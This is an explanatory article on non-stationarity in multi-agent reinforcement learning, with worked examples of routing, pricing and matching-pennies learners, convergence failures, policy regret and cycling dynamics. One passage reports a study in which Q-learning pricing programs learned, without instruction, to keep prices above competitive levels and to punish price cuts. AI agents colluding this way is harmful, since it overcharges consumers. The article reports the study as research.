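# Non-stationarity in multi-agent learning: feedback loops among learning agents and the comparison with market flash crashes

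## Learning agents, games and feedback: the background

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning that deals with several programs, called agents, learning at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to its experience, much of which comes from what the other agents do. When the other agents change their behaviour, the results of its own actions change too, even if nothing else in the environment has. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It can prevent a group of agents from ever settling into stable behaviour, and it is often compared to what happens in stock markets with many automated traders, especially the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. Assessing this comparison requires some terms from reinforcement learning, game theory and the study of feedback.

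### One agent learning from reward

In a simple example, two delivery companies, Ash and Birch, send vans across the same river every morning, either by a short road over the bridge or by a longer ring road. Each company uses a routing program, the *agent*, to choose the road. The agent's *action* is the road it chooses, and the *state* is the situation in which it chooses, here whether or not there are roadworks on the bridge. After each trip the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Here the reward is the negative of the travel time in minutes, so shorter trips score higher. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. For example, a policy could be to take the bridge with probability 0.9 when there are no roadworks and never when there are.

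Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy by trial and error. The reward does not tell the agent which action to take, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, point out; it only scores the action the agent took. So a simple learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and corrects it after every trip:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observed reward − old estimate)

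Suppose Birch sends its vans over the bridge on a random half of all mornings. The bridge takes Ash 20 minutes without Birch's vans and 40 with them, so the average is 30 and a well-informed estimate is −30. One morning both fleets use the bridge, and Ash's program records −40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is −30 + 0.1 × (−40 + 30) = −31. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would be −35, which is a large change after one bad morning.

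The right learning rate depends on whether the environment changes. A common method is to shrink the rate over time, slowly enough that the agent can still overcome a bad start and fast enough that its estimates settle. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, trace this method to work on statistics from 1951. Setting the rate to 1/k on the k-th trip does this, and makes the estimate a plain average in which the hundredth trip counts for one per cent. A constant rate gives recent trips more weight, so the estimate never quite settles but can follow a change in the traffic. The agent also has to explore by occasionally taking the road that looks worse, because it learns nothing about a road it never takes.

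Many actions affect more than the next reward. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, accounts for this with the same update, but it replaces the observed reward with that reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the estimated value, makes later rewards count for less.

The standard model for a single learner is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting distribution and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state that don't depend on earlier history. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with a Mars rover returning to base, which can go down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being wrecked (−10), or take a longer and safer route. The longer route is best with a discount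 factor of 0.95 and the slope is best with 0.5, but the odds on the slope stay at one half however often the rover tries it. An environment is *stationary* if the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of outcomes and rewards. According to Zhang, Yang and Başar's survey of the theory, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Q-learning provably reaches the correct values in a stationary environment with finitely many states and actions if the learning rate shrinks in the right way.

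Ash's problem is stationary too, as long as Birch goes on tossing its coin. Birch's vans are then no different from rain.

### Several agents: Markov games and equilibria

Once Birch's program also chooses with a purpose, the right model is a *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has several agents, each with its own actions and its own reward function. Both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents taken together. With one agent it reduces to a Markov decision process. With one state it becomes a single game that the agents play over and over, and if every morning is alike, the two companies are in exactly that position. Their travel times in minutes might be these:

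| | Birch takes the bridge | Birch takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash takes the bridge** | Ash 40, Birch 40 | Ash 20, Birch 30 |
| **Ash takes the ring road** | Ash 30, Birch 20 | Ash 50, Birch 50 |

A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most, given the policies of the others. Ash's best response is the ring road if Birch always takes the bridge (30 minutes against 40), and the bridge if Birch always takes the ring road. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The road game has three equilibria. In two of them, the companies take different roads. In the third, each independently takes the bridge with probability 3/4, and neither has a reason to change because each road then takes 35 minutes on average.

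John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one equilibrium. The theorem does not select among multiple equilibria or describe how agents would reach one. Game theorists usually assume that the players know the whole payoff table, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that the players know none of it and must learn from their own rewards.

How much the agents' interests conflict matters a great deal. In a *zero-sum game* the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one agent's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and its only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move a third of the time. In a *common-interest game* all agents receive the same reward, like a team of warehouse robots scored on total deliveries. Most situations fall in between, including the road game, where both companies want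 to avoid a jam but each would rather have the bridge.

A game with aligned interests can still have a bad equilibrium. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between two roads, a shorter one without right of way and a longer one with it, in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*. In one equilibrium, all the drivers take the short road and the average trip is 53.1 seconds. In another, they all take the long road and the average is 65.9 seconds, because no driver gains by being the only one to switch.

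In the same simulation, when one self-driving car replaced one human driver, every algorithm that Psarou and colleagues tried found the best road quickly. When ten cars learned at once, five of seven algorithms were still choosing more or less at random after 8,000 simulated days. In runs that began in the good equilibrium, average travel times with these five rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as four learners. Non-stationarity is probably not the whole explanation, since Psarou and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the design of the algorithms. But soft actor-critic, which failed in the group, had done well alone.

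### Learning as a path

The simulation shows that agents may not settle into an equilibrium. To describe what they do instead, researchers study the *learning dynamics*, the path that all the agents' policies take together as they learn. Albrecht and colleagues write each step as a function that takes the current joint policy and the data so far and returns the next joint policy. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that equilibrium concepts give no insight into how agents reach an equilibrium, and that this process can matter as much as the equilibrium itself.

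The path may end at a *fixed point*, a joint policy that the learning rule leaves unchanged. It may enter a *cycle* and keep passing through the same policies. It may also be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails, even though the rule contains no randomness.

Even a simple update rule can produce a cycle. Suppose both companies start on the bridge, and each evening both programs switch to whichever road would have been better against the other's choice that day. On the first evening, both switch to the ring road. They lose 50 minutes there the next day, so that evening both switch back. They repeat this forever and average 45 minutes, which is worse than in any of the three equilibria. If they update on alternate evenings instead, Ash moves to the ring road, Birch stays on the bridge, and neither switches again. The incentives are the same in both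 cases, so the difference comes only from the timing of the updates.

A fixed point of learning need not be an equilibrium, although a good learning rule should make the two coincide. Suppose both programs estimate −40 for the bridge and −50 for the ring road, based on mornings when they happened to take the same road, and neither explores. Both will stay on the bridge, and each new trip will confirm the estimate of −40. Learning has stopped, although either company could save ten minutes by switching to the ring road alone.

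Learning agents can cycle through policies even when their programs work correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that algorithms that learn by estimating values can fail to converge to a stationary equilibrium in games with mixed interests, and that this led theorists to define a "cyclic equilibrium", in which the agents rotate through a fixed set of policies. In some games, the average of the policies over time approaches a Nash equilibrium while the policies themselves keep changing. That may be enough for a mathematician, but people affected by the policies still have to deal with the swings.

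### Damping and amplifying feedback

Feedback occurs when the effect of an action influences the next action. A thermostat is a standard example of *damping* feedback. It turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, so each deviation triggers a response that shrinks it. A microphone near its own loudspeaker produces *amplifying* feedback. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks that up too. Within a second or so the noise becomes a howl, which stops growing only because the amplifier has reached its limit.

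Whether a disturbance grows or dies out depends on the *loop gain*, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies it. After ten trips, a gain of 0.5 reduces a disturbance to about a thousandth of its original size, while a gain of 1.2 makes it about six times as large.

A corrective response can keep a disturbance going if it is too strong or if everyone makes it at once. Congestion looks like damping feedback, since a crowded bridge drives vans away, but the two companies above switched endlessly between the two roads because both moved their whole fleets in response to the same jam at the same time.

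### Three loops at three speeds

Feedback among agents can run through their actions, through their learning or through the decisions of the people who own them.

In the *reaction loop*, the agents' rules stay fixed while the agents respond to one another's actions. Suppose both routing programs read a live traffic map and divert vans whenever the bridge is slower than the ring road. Ash's vans turn off, the bridge clears, Birch's vans head for it, and it fills up again. This can happen several times in a morning without either program's rule changing. Among trading programs, the same kind of loop can complete a cycle in thousandths of a second.

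The *learning loop* is slower here. After each day's trips, Ash's program updates its estimates and so its policy. This changes the traffic Birch's program learns from, and Birch's new policy then changes the traffic for Ash. In the *replacement loop*, people make the changes. Birch's managers see in the quarterly figures that Ash delivers faster, so they buy a new routing program or have the old one retrained. Some months later, Ash does the same.

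These speeds are typical, but they can vary. A program that updates after every trade can learn about as fast as its rivals react, and a firm that retrains its models every night has a quick replacement loop. The loops are also nested, because the slower ones set the rules the faster ones follow. Evidence about one loop therefore does not apply to another without further argument. For example, a runaway among programs with fixed rules is not in itself a failure of learning.

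Agents built on language models are hard to classify as either reacting or learning. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed once it is deployed. An agent built on it can still adapt, because its actions depend on its context, the text the model receives at that moment, and many agents also keep notes from earlier tasks and read them back later. If a dispatching agent notes "bridge jammed three Tuesdays running, use the ring road", it will choose differently next Tuesday even if the weather and traffic report are the same.

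A change in an agent's behaviour belongs to the learning loop if past experience makes the agent respond differently to the same outward situation, because that difference is what matters to the other agents on the road. The experience can be stored in weights, in a table or in a page of notes. An agent with a frozen model can therefore learn, even though the model is still one fixed rule that turns a history into an action. Ash's simple learner also has a fixed update formula, and only its stored numbers change. Diverting a van because of this morning's traffic report is still a reaction, and if the company swaps the underlying model for a newer one because a rival has done so, that is replacement.

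## How other learners change an agent's environment

A Markov game has fixed rules that give the probability of each next state and the reward to each agent for every joint action. But a single agent chooses only its own part of the joint action, and the other agents' policies determine the rest. The agent therefore experiences the game averaged over the others' possible actions, and this average can shift whenever one of them learns.

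### The averaged game

Write aᵢ for the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the other agents, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose those actions in state s. The transition probabilities that agent i experiences are

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every combination of actions open to the others. Its expected rewards are the same kind of average:

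rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In the road game, Ash's trip over the bridge averages 30 minutes if Birch uses the bridge on half of all mornings. If Birch's program learns to use it nine mornings in ten, the average rises to 38 minutes. The increase comes entirely from the change in Birch's policy, π₋ᵢ, since the width of the bridge and the terms P and Rᵢ on the right-hand side stay the same.

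The formulas also show when other agents leave agent i's environment stationary. If their policies are constant, Pᵢ is constant too, even if those policies are random. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that ordinary single-agent algorithms are then enough. The others' learning also doesn't matter if their actions have no effect on agent i's outcomes. Otherwise, the absolute changes in Pᵢ, summed over all next states, can't exceed the absolute changes in π₋ᵢ, summed over all the others' actions, so the environment changes slowly when the other agents learn slowly.

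### How far a learner lags behind

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions. Action L gives a reward of 1 if the learner's partner goes left and 0 otherwise, while the other action always gives 0.5. The partner has gone left 80% of the time for a long while, so the learner estimates L's value at 0.8 and plays L. Then the partner changes its policy and goes left only 30% of the time. L's expected reward is now 0.3, so the learner should switch to the other action at once.

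Suppose every play of L pays exactly its new average, 0.3, so that luck plays no part. With a learning rate of 0.1, each play closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and 0.3, so after n plays the estimate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. It falls from 0.8 to 0.75, then to 0.705, reaching 0.515 after eight plays and dropping below 0.5, to 0.494, on the ninth. By then the learner has forgone 0.2 in reward on each of nine plays, or 1.8 in total.

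A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, to two plays at a rate of 0.5. But actual rewards are 1 or 0, so at that rate a single miss lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. The learner would abandon L after one miss, and misses occur on a fifth of plays even when the partner hasn't changed. At a rate of 0.1, it would abandon L only after five misses in a row.

A shrinking learning rate suits a stationary environment but does worst when the partner's behaviour changes. If the learner has already played L 100 times and keeps a plain average, it needs more than 150 further plays before the average drops below 0.5. After 1,000 plays, it would need more than 1,500. With a shrinking rate, the learner therefore becomes slower to notice a change the longer it has been learning. A constant rate avoids this, but the learner never stops reacting to noise. No single rate suits both a partner that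 has settled and one that hasn't, and the learner doesn't know which it has.

After the learner switches, its estimate for L stays at 0.494 until it plays L again, so if the partner goes back to 80%, the learner will find out only by exploring. Each exploratory move also adds to the changes that the partner has to cope with, if the partner is learning too.

### Why the guarantee for Q-learning lapses

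Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must keep a separate table entry for each action in each state and try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify, since their sum grows without limit but the sum of their squares stays below 1.65. A constant rate does not qualify because its squares also add up to infinity.

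In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card, with the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and they build an artificial environment from the deck. To find out what an action leads to in a given state, one searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin weighted by the learning rate to decide whether to replay the card or keep searching. They first show that the agent's value estimates are always exactly correct for this artificial environment. They then show that it comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows, because the cards are unbiased samples of one fixed process.

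With a partner that learns, the first half still holds, but the second doesn't, because the cards now come from a different process for each policy the partner has had. In the example above, after nine plays under the new policy, older cards still carry 39% of the weight in the learner's estimate. The estimate of 0.494 is the correct value of L for a partner that goes left 49% of the time, which was never the partner's policy.

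Q-learning can still converge when other agents are learning, but there is no general guarantee that it will. If the partner eventually stops changing, the learner can correct its outdated estimates because its learning rates add up to infinity. Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, proved convergence for one type of independent learner in repeated games.

Many modern agents make the problem worse by storing past experience in a *replay buffer* and training on random samples from it. Mixing old and new situations this way stabilizes a neural network's training. But if the learner above trains on its last 1,000 plays of L, it needs over 600 plays under the partner's new policy before the buffer's average drops below 0.5.

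Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, studied simulated computer networks in which each learning router chose which neighbour to forward requests to. Without a buffer of stored experience, a router's rewards swung widely from one training episode to the next. With a buffer, the swings were smaller, but the rewards stopped rising as training went on and the router responded more slowly to sudden changes. Some methods partly correct the problems with stored experience.

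### Drift and response

Environments also change for reasons unrelated to other learners. Terry and Grammel (2020), in *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes*, give the example of a lift controller, which faces different demand over a day or a week. One established model of these changes assumes that the environment has a few hidden modes, such as morning rush and quiet afternoon, and seldom switches between them. Terry and Grammel argue that this model is poorly suited to groups of learners, since every combination of the others' policies would count as a separate mode and the switching might never stop.

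One paper proposes treating the effect of other learners as a loss of information. If the agents in a group knew half of what they needed to know about one another, and have just learned another tenth of it, an outside agent loses 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or a sixth, of what it knew about that group. The paper does not test this proposal, but the proposal captures the fact that one agent's progress can undo another's.

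A more important difference from the weather is that a partner may respond to the learner's actions. Suppose the partner goes left with probability 0.8 − 0.5x, where x is the share of recent rounds in which the learner played L. The more often the learner plays L, the less often this partner goes left. The average reward for L is about 0.8 if the learner hardly ever plays it and 0.3 if the learner always does, so L has no single value to estimate.

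The learner's average reward is x(0.8 − 0.5x) + 0.5(1 − x), which peaks at 0.545 when x = 0.3. A learner that assumes its actions don't affect its partner will miss this peak. At x = 0.3, L yields 0.65 and the alternative yields 0.5, so the learner plays L more often. It has a reason to keep doing so until x reaches 0.6, where both actions yield 0.5 and the learner earns no more than if it had never played L. If each side reacts to the other with a delay, the two can overshoot this point and start to cycle.

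Faster tracking, the natural remedy for drift, does not help here. Even a learner that always knew the partner's current policy exactly, and chose the better action against it, would be drawn towards 0.6. To do better, it would have to account for how its own choices change the partner's policy.

*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) sets out formal conditions under which the presence of other learners breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action are enough to give the odds of what comes next. It introduces the concept of divergent learning paths, where two histories can bring a learner to the same state but its partner has learned different things in each, so the same action has different odds of leading to a given outcome. It also introduces a concept for whether the learner can observe the effects of the others' actions.

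In principle, a learner could restore the Markov property by including in the state everything its partner has stored. The partner's policy changes, but the rule by which it learns is usually fixed, so the odds of each outcome would be fixed again. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe any such agent by a function that turns its history of observations into a policy. But the learner can rarely observe what its partner has stored, and using the history of play instead produces far too many states. With two agents and two actions each, there are about a trillion possible histories of the last 20 rounds alone.

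### Regret when the other side adapts

Researchers usually grade a learner in a game by its *regret*, the reward it missed by not playing the best single action throughout. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that this measure is misleading when the other side reacts to the learner's actions.

Two shops each set a high or a low price every day. If both go high, each earns 3. If both go low, each earns 1. If only one goes low, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. The second shop starts high and then copies the first shop's price from the day before. If the first shop always goes low, over 100 days it earns 4 once and then 1 on each of 99 days, for a total of 103. Its regret is zero because, given the prices the second shop actually set, going high would have earned less on every day. But if the first shop had gone high every day,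 the second would have stayed high too, and the first would have earned 300.

Regret misses this because it replaces the learner's action on each day while leaving the rival's behaviour as it was. Let rₜ be the reward on day t, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far, x₁ to xₜ. With rewards in place of the losses that Arora and colleagues use, and leaving out the averaging over chance, the two measures are:

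regret = max over y of Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)

policy regret = max over y of Σ rₜ(y, …, y) − Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)

*Policy regret* compares the learner's result with the result it would have had if it had played y from the beginning and the other side had reacted to that. For the shop that always goes low, it is 300 − 103 = 197. Ordinary regret can also be the larger of the two. A shop that always goes high has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 100, because on any one day it could have undercut its rival and earned 4 instead of 3. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines how the two measures are related.

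No learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first action. The adversary picks an action the learner might well play first. If the learner does play it, the learner's loss is 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, its loss is 0 in every round. The learner can't undo its first action, but its ordinary regret is still zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

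There is a remedy when the adversary has a limited memory and reacts only to the learner's last m actions. The learner divides time into blocks longer than m, sticks to one action in each block, and updates once per block on the average result. At most the first m rounds of a block reflect actions from earlier blocks. In the shop example, with blocks of ten days, a high-price block after a low one averages 2.7 and a low-price block after a high one averages 1.3, so the learner can see that high prices earn more. Using blocks slows learning, however. An algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds gets a policy regret that grows with the two-thirds power. Ignoring constants, the policy regret over a million rounds would be 10,000, compared with a regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm.

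It is less clear how much this helps against another learner. A copycat has a one-day memory, but a learner's plain average includes every past observation. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 is closer to the copycat, since an observation 50 rounds old has only about half a per cent of its original weight.

### Five ways of treating other learners

In their survey, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five categories by what each algorithm assumes about the other agents. They call all of these other agents "opponents", including teammates.

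| Category | Assumption about the others | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Their policies never change | Q-learning | What it has learned goes out of date when they do |
| Forget | They change, so recent experience counts most | WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its learning rate as it goes | Loses its convergence guarantee if the other agent learns by a different method |
| Respond to target opponents | They belong to a known type | Minimax-Q, which expects the other agent to minimise its reward | Does poorly against other types |
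| Learn opponent models | They switch now and then between fixed policies | RL-CD, which learns a model of the opponent's current policy | Overlooks opponents that reason about the learner |
| Theory of mind | They reason about the learner in turn | Cognitive hierarchy, which stacks levels of reasoning | Needs a starting level set in advance, and can take heavy computation |

The categories are ordered by complexity, and the survey states explicitly that a later category need not contain better solutions. The survey also distinguishes between opponents that don't adapt, opponents that adapt slowly (with a limit on how much their policy can change from one step to the next), and opponents that may change abruptly. The partner that jumped from 80% to 30% changed abruptly, and an algorithm designed for slow change may have no guarantee against such a partner.

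Theory of mind, the survey's most elaborate category, is less suited to learning partners than its name suggests. Five of the seven algorithms the survey lists in this category assume an opponent that doesn't adapt. They model the opponent's reasoning to a fixed depth but don't account for changes in that reasoning over time.

### When independent learners settle anyway

Despite these problems, methods in the first category often work when several agents learn together. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent learners on 16 combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II. Each learner controlled one unit, saw only what was near it, and received the same reward as its teammates. The study compared an independent version of PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly,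 with methods that use information about the whole battlefield in training.

The independent learners matched or beat these methods on several maps. On a hard map called "corridor", they won 80% of test battles, while a version of PPO with a centralised value estimate won none. On another hard map, they won 60% and the centralised version won 9%. On the easiest maps, both won almost every battle.

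*Policy clipping* was decisive. PPO removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, here 20%, so there is little to gain from moving a probability of 0.5 outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Without any clipping, the learners performed poorly on all six maps where the researchers tried this, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping prevents occasional disastrous updates that would also disrupt the other learners. That fits the limit derived above, since small steps by each agent mean small changes in everyone else's environment, but the experiments don't measure this effect directly.

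The test was mild in other ways too. All the units shared one set of network parameters, so they never diverged as separately trained agents can. They had a common goal, and their enemy was the game's built-in program, which doesn't learn.

Later results with fewer of these advantages were worse, such as the failures among ten self-driving cars in the simulation by Psarou and colleagues. In another case, Tayeen and colleagues had four routers learn separately in a network with one sender and one receiver. The routers never settled, and a simple rule that always used the path with the shortest delay beat their throughput by 10 to 36%. When only one router learned, its rewards were higher and steadier than when a second learned beside it.

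That comparison is suggestive, but the second router also made ordinary beginner's mistakes, which would have hurt the first one even if the two had not been adjusting to each other. Delayed rewards and a limited view of the network also played a part. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat list non-stationarity as one of five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. Another is that one agent's random exploration adds noise to the experience the others learn from. A group's failure to learn is therefore weak evidence of non-stationarity until someone has ruled out the other causes.

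Even when learners settle, the result may be bad for other people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, usually with two sellers, and ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Each program treated its rivals' recent prices as part of the state. The researchers write that stationarity is "inevitably lost" in such a game, and that nobody can know in advance whether the programs will reach a stable outcome.

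The programs nevertheless settled on stable prices, well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the old level. This punishment is a reaction loop, since it follows from rules that have stopped changing, but the programs arrived at those rules through the learning loop. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

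This took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would last almost 23 years, and at one a minute, about four and a half months. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose slow learners and did not specify the time scale. In a real market, costs, customers and rival software would have to stay stable long enough for this to happen, or the programs would have to learn much faster.

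## When learners chase one another in cycles

Those pricing programs eventually stopped changing, but learners with opposed interests may never stop. The simplest case is matching pennies, in which two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins a point from Odd if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Suppose Even mostly shows heads. Odd learns to show tails, so Even learns to show tails as well. Odd then switches to heads, Even follows, and the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time.

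### Two agents and one equation

Let x be the amount by which Odd's probability of heads exceeds one half, and let y be the same for Even. Even wins 4xy points per round on average, so Even tries to raise xy by changing y, and Odd tries to lower it by changing x. Removing the factor of four and the limits on x and y gives a standard test problem for learning rules, with its equilibrium at x = y = 0. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses it as a toy version of training in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

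Suppose each agent moves in the direction that helps it, with learning rate η (eta), and both update at the same moment:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from equilibrium. The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows 1% per step, and the distance itself doubles in about 139 steps. One trip around the equilibrium takes 63 steps and leaves the agents 37% farther out, a loop gain of 1.37. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the gain to about 1.03 per trip, so the agents still drift outward. This happens even though there is no randomness and both agents know exactly which direction is better for them at each step.

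Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the spiral geometrically. If both agents adjusted continuously, they would move in a circle centred on the equilibrium. A real algorithm takes discrete steps along the tangent, so each step ends slightly outside the circle it started on, and the agents spiral outward.

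The spiral disappears if the agents take turns, with Odd moving first and Even responding to the new x instead of the old one. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant. For any η below 2, this keeps the agents on an ellipse, and at η = 0.1 their distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5%. Alternating updates ended the chase in the road game, but here they only stop it from growing. Some modified updates, which turn each step slightly inwards, do make the same example converge.

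### Why so many learning rules go round

Circling also occurs with other learning rules. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) examines a broad family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each agent keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned so far. It then plays the mix of actions that maximises this total minus a penalty, which usually favours mixes that keep every action in use. Different penalties give different rules, including gradient steps like those above.

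For zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Their proof tracks a small cloud of starting points, described by the differences between the running totals. The cloud may stretch and bend, but its volume never changes, so it can't collapse into an equilibrium. A second quantity, like the squared distance on the circle, stays constant along each path and keeps the cloud within bounds. Because the cloud keeps its volume and stays within those bounds, it must eventually overlap a region it has already visited.

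The result holds even if the agents use different penalties, and it extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours. If some actions appear in no equilibrium, the agents gradually abandon them and then wander among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and no agent randomises in it.

Meanwhile, each agent's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, so low regret is no evidence that the agents have settled. But the theorem assumes that the agents adjust continuously. If they follow the same rules in simultaneous discrete steps, their strategies drift away from equilibrium, as in the xy example, and the motion can become chaotic.

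### Shapley's game

An older rule, *fictitious play*, has each player choose the best response to the opponent's whole record of past actions. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the players' average behaviour under this rule approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games. Some theorists conjectured that this held for all games until Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave a counterexample with three actions per player.

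In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match, and the second scores a point if its number is one lower than the first's, with 3 counting as one lower than 1. Otherwise nobody scores. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number a third of the time.

Suppose both start with 1. The first player is scoring and stays put, while the second sees a record full of 1s and moves to 3. Once the second has played 3 often enough, the first also moves to 3, and the second then moves to 2. Play passes through the pairs 11, 13, 33, 32, 22 and 21, then returns to 11. Because each player weighs all past rounds equally, each switch takes longer than the last. Eventually, each run of identical rounds is about 47% longer than the one before, and a full circuit takes almost ten times as long as the previous one. Each run then makes up about a third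 of the entire history when it ends, which is enough to keep the averages circling the equilibrium at a distance, never reaching it. An observer who watched for 5,000 rounds in the middle of a run of 10,000 would probably conclude that the players had settled.

The cycle is not bad for the players, because one or the other scores in every round, whereas a third of rounds at the equilibrium pass without a score.

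Shapley's argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so small changes to them make no difference. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that a cycle is stable under a continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a smoother rule from the regularized family. The starting point can matter, though. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started the players of one such game from random mixed strategies, and about a third of the runs converged to equilibrium.

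### Cycles in games with several states

In a Markov game, a chase can arise even if only one agent acts at a time and both can see everything. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), give an example that amounts to two players passing a token. Whoever has the token chooses each round whether to keep it or send it across, with these rewards:

| | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
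|---|---|---|
| **First player keeps** | 1 | 0 |
| **First player sends** | 0 | 3 |
| **Second player keeps** | 3 | 1 |
| **Second player sends** | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 3/4. If the second player always keeps the token, the first should send it, because sending is worth 9 and keeping is worth 4. But if the first always sends, the second should send it back, because sending is worth 5.1 and keeping is worth 4. The first then does better to keep the token, and once it does, the second should keep it too, which restarts the cycle. In the only equilibrium with policies that don't change over time, both players randomize, although neither needs to conceal its choice. The first sends with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 5/12.

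*Value iteration*, the planning counterpart of Q-learning, repeatedly recomputes the value of each action in each state. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that in games like this one, even the exact action values at equilibrium aren't enough to determine the equilibrium policy, because another game has the same action values but a different equilibrium. Value iteration instead finds a repeating cycle of policies. These policies form a cyclic equilibrium when played in reverse order, meaning that no agent gains by deviating at any stage of the cycle.

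Such cycles seem easy to find. In randomly generated games where the players took turns, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. In larger games with simultaneous moves, none of the versions tested found an unchanging equilibrium in 26% of cases, while one version found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. But a cyclic equilibrium requires all agents to know which stage of the cycle they are in. Independent learners don't share this knowledge, so their cycling is not an equilibrium in this sense.

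### What an average is worth

In the xy example with alternating updates, the agents keep circling the equilibrium, but their average position approaches it, just as the average position of a clock hand's tip is the centre of the dial. Each step changes x by −η times the current y, so the past values of y sum to the total change in x divided by −η. Since x stays within bounds, the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps the agents' average position is within about 2% of their starting distance from equilibrium, although the agents themselves are still roughly as far away as when they started.

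Gidel and colleagues show that averaging does not always help, because with simultaneous updates the average diverges too. After 1,000 steps the agents are 145 times as far from equilibrium as at the start, and their average is nearly one and a half times as far. The averages do converge when the agents are choosing real coin probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1.

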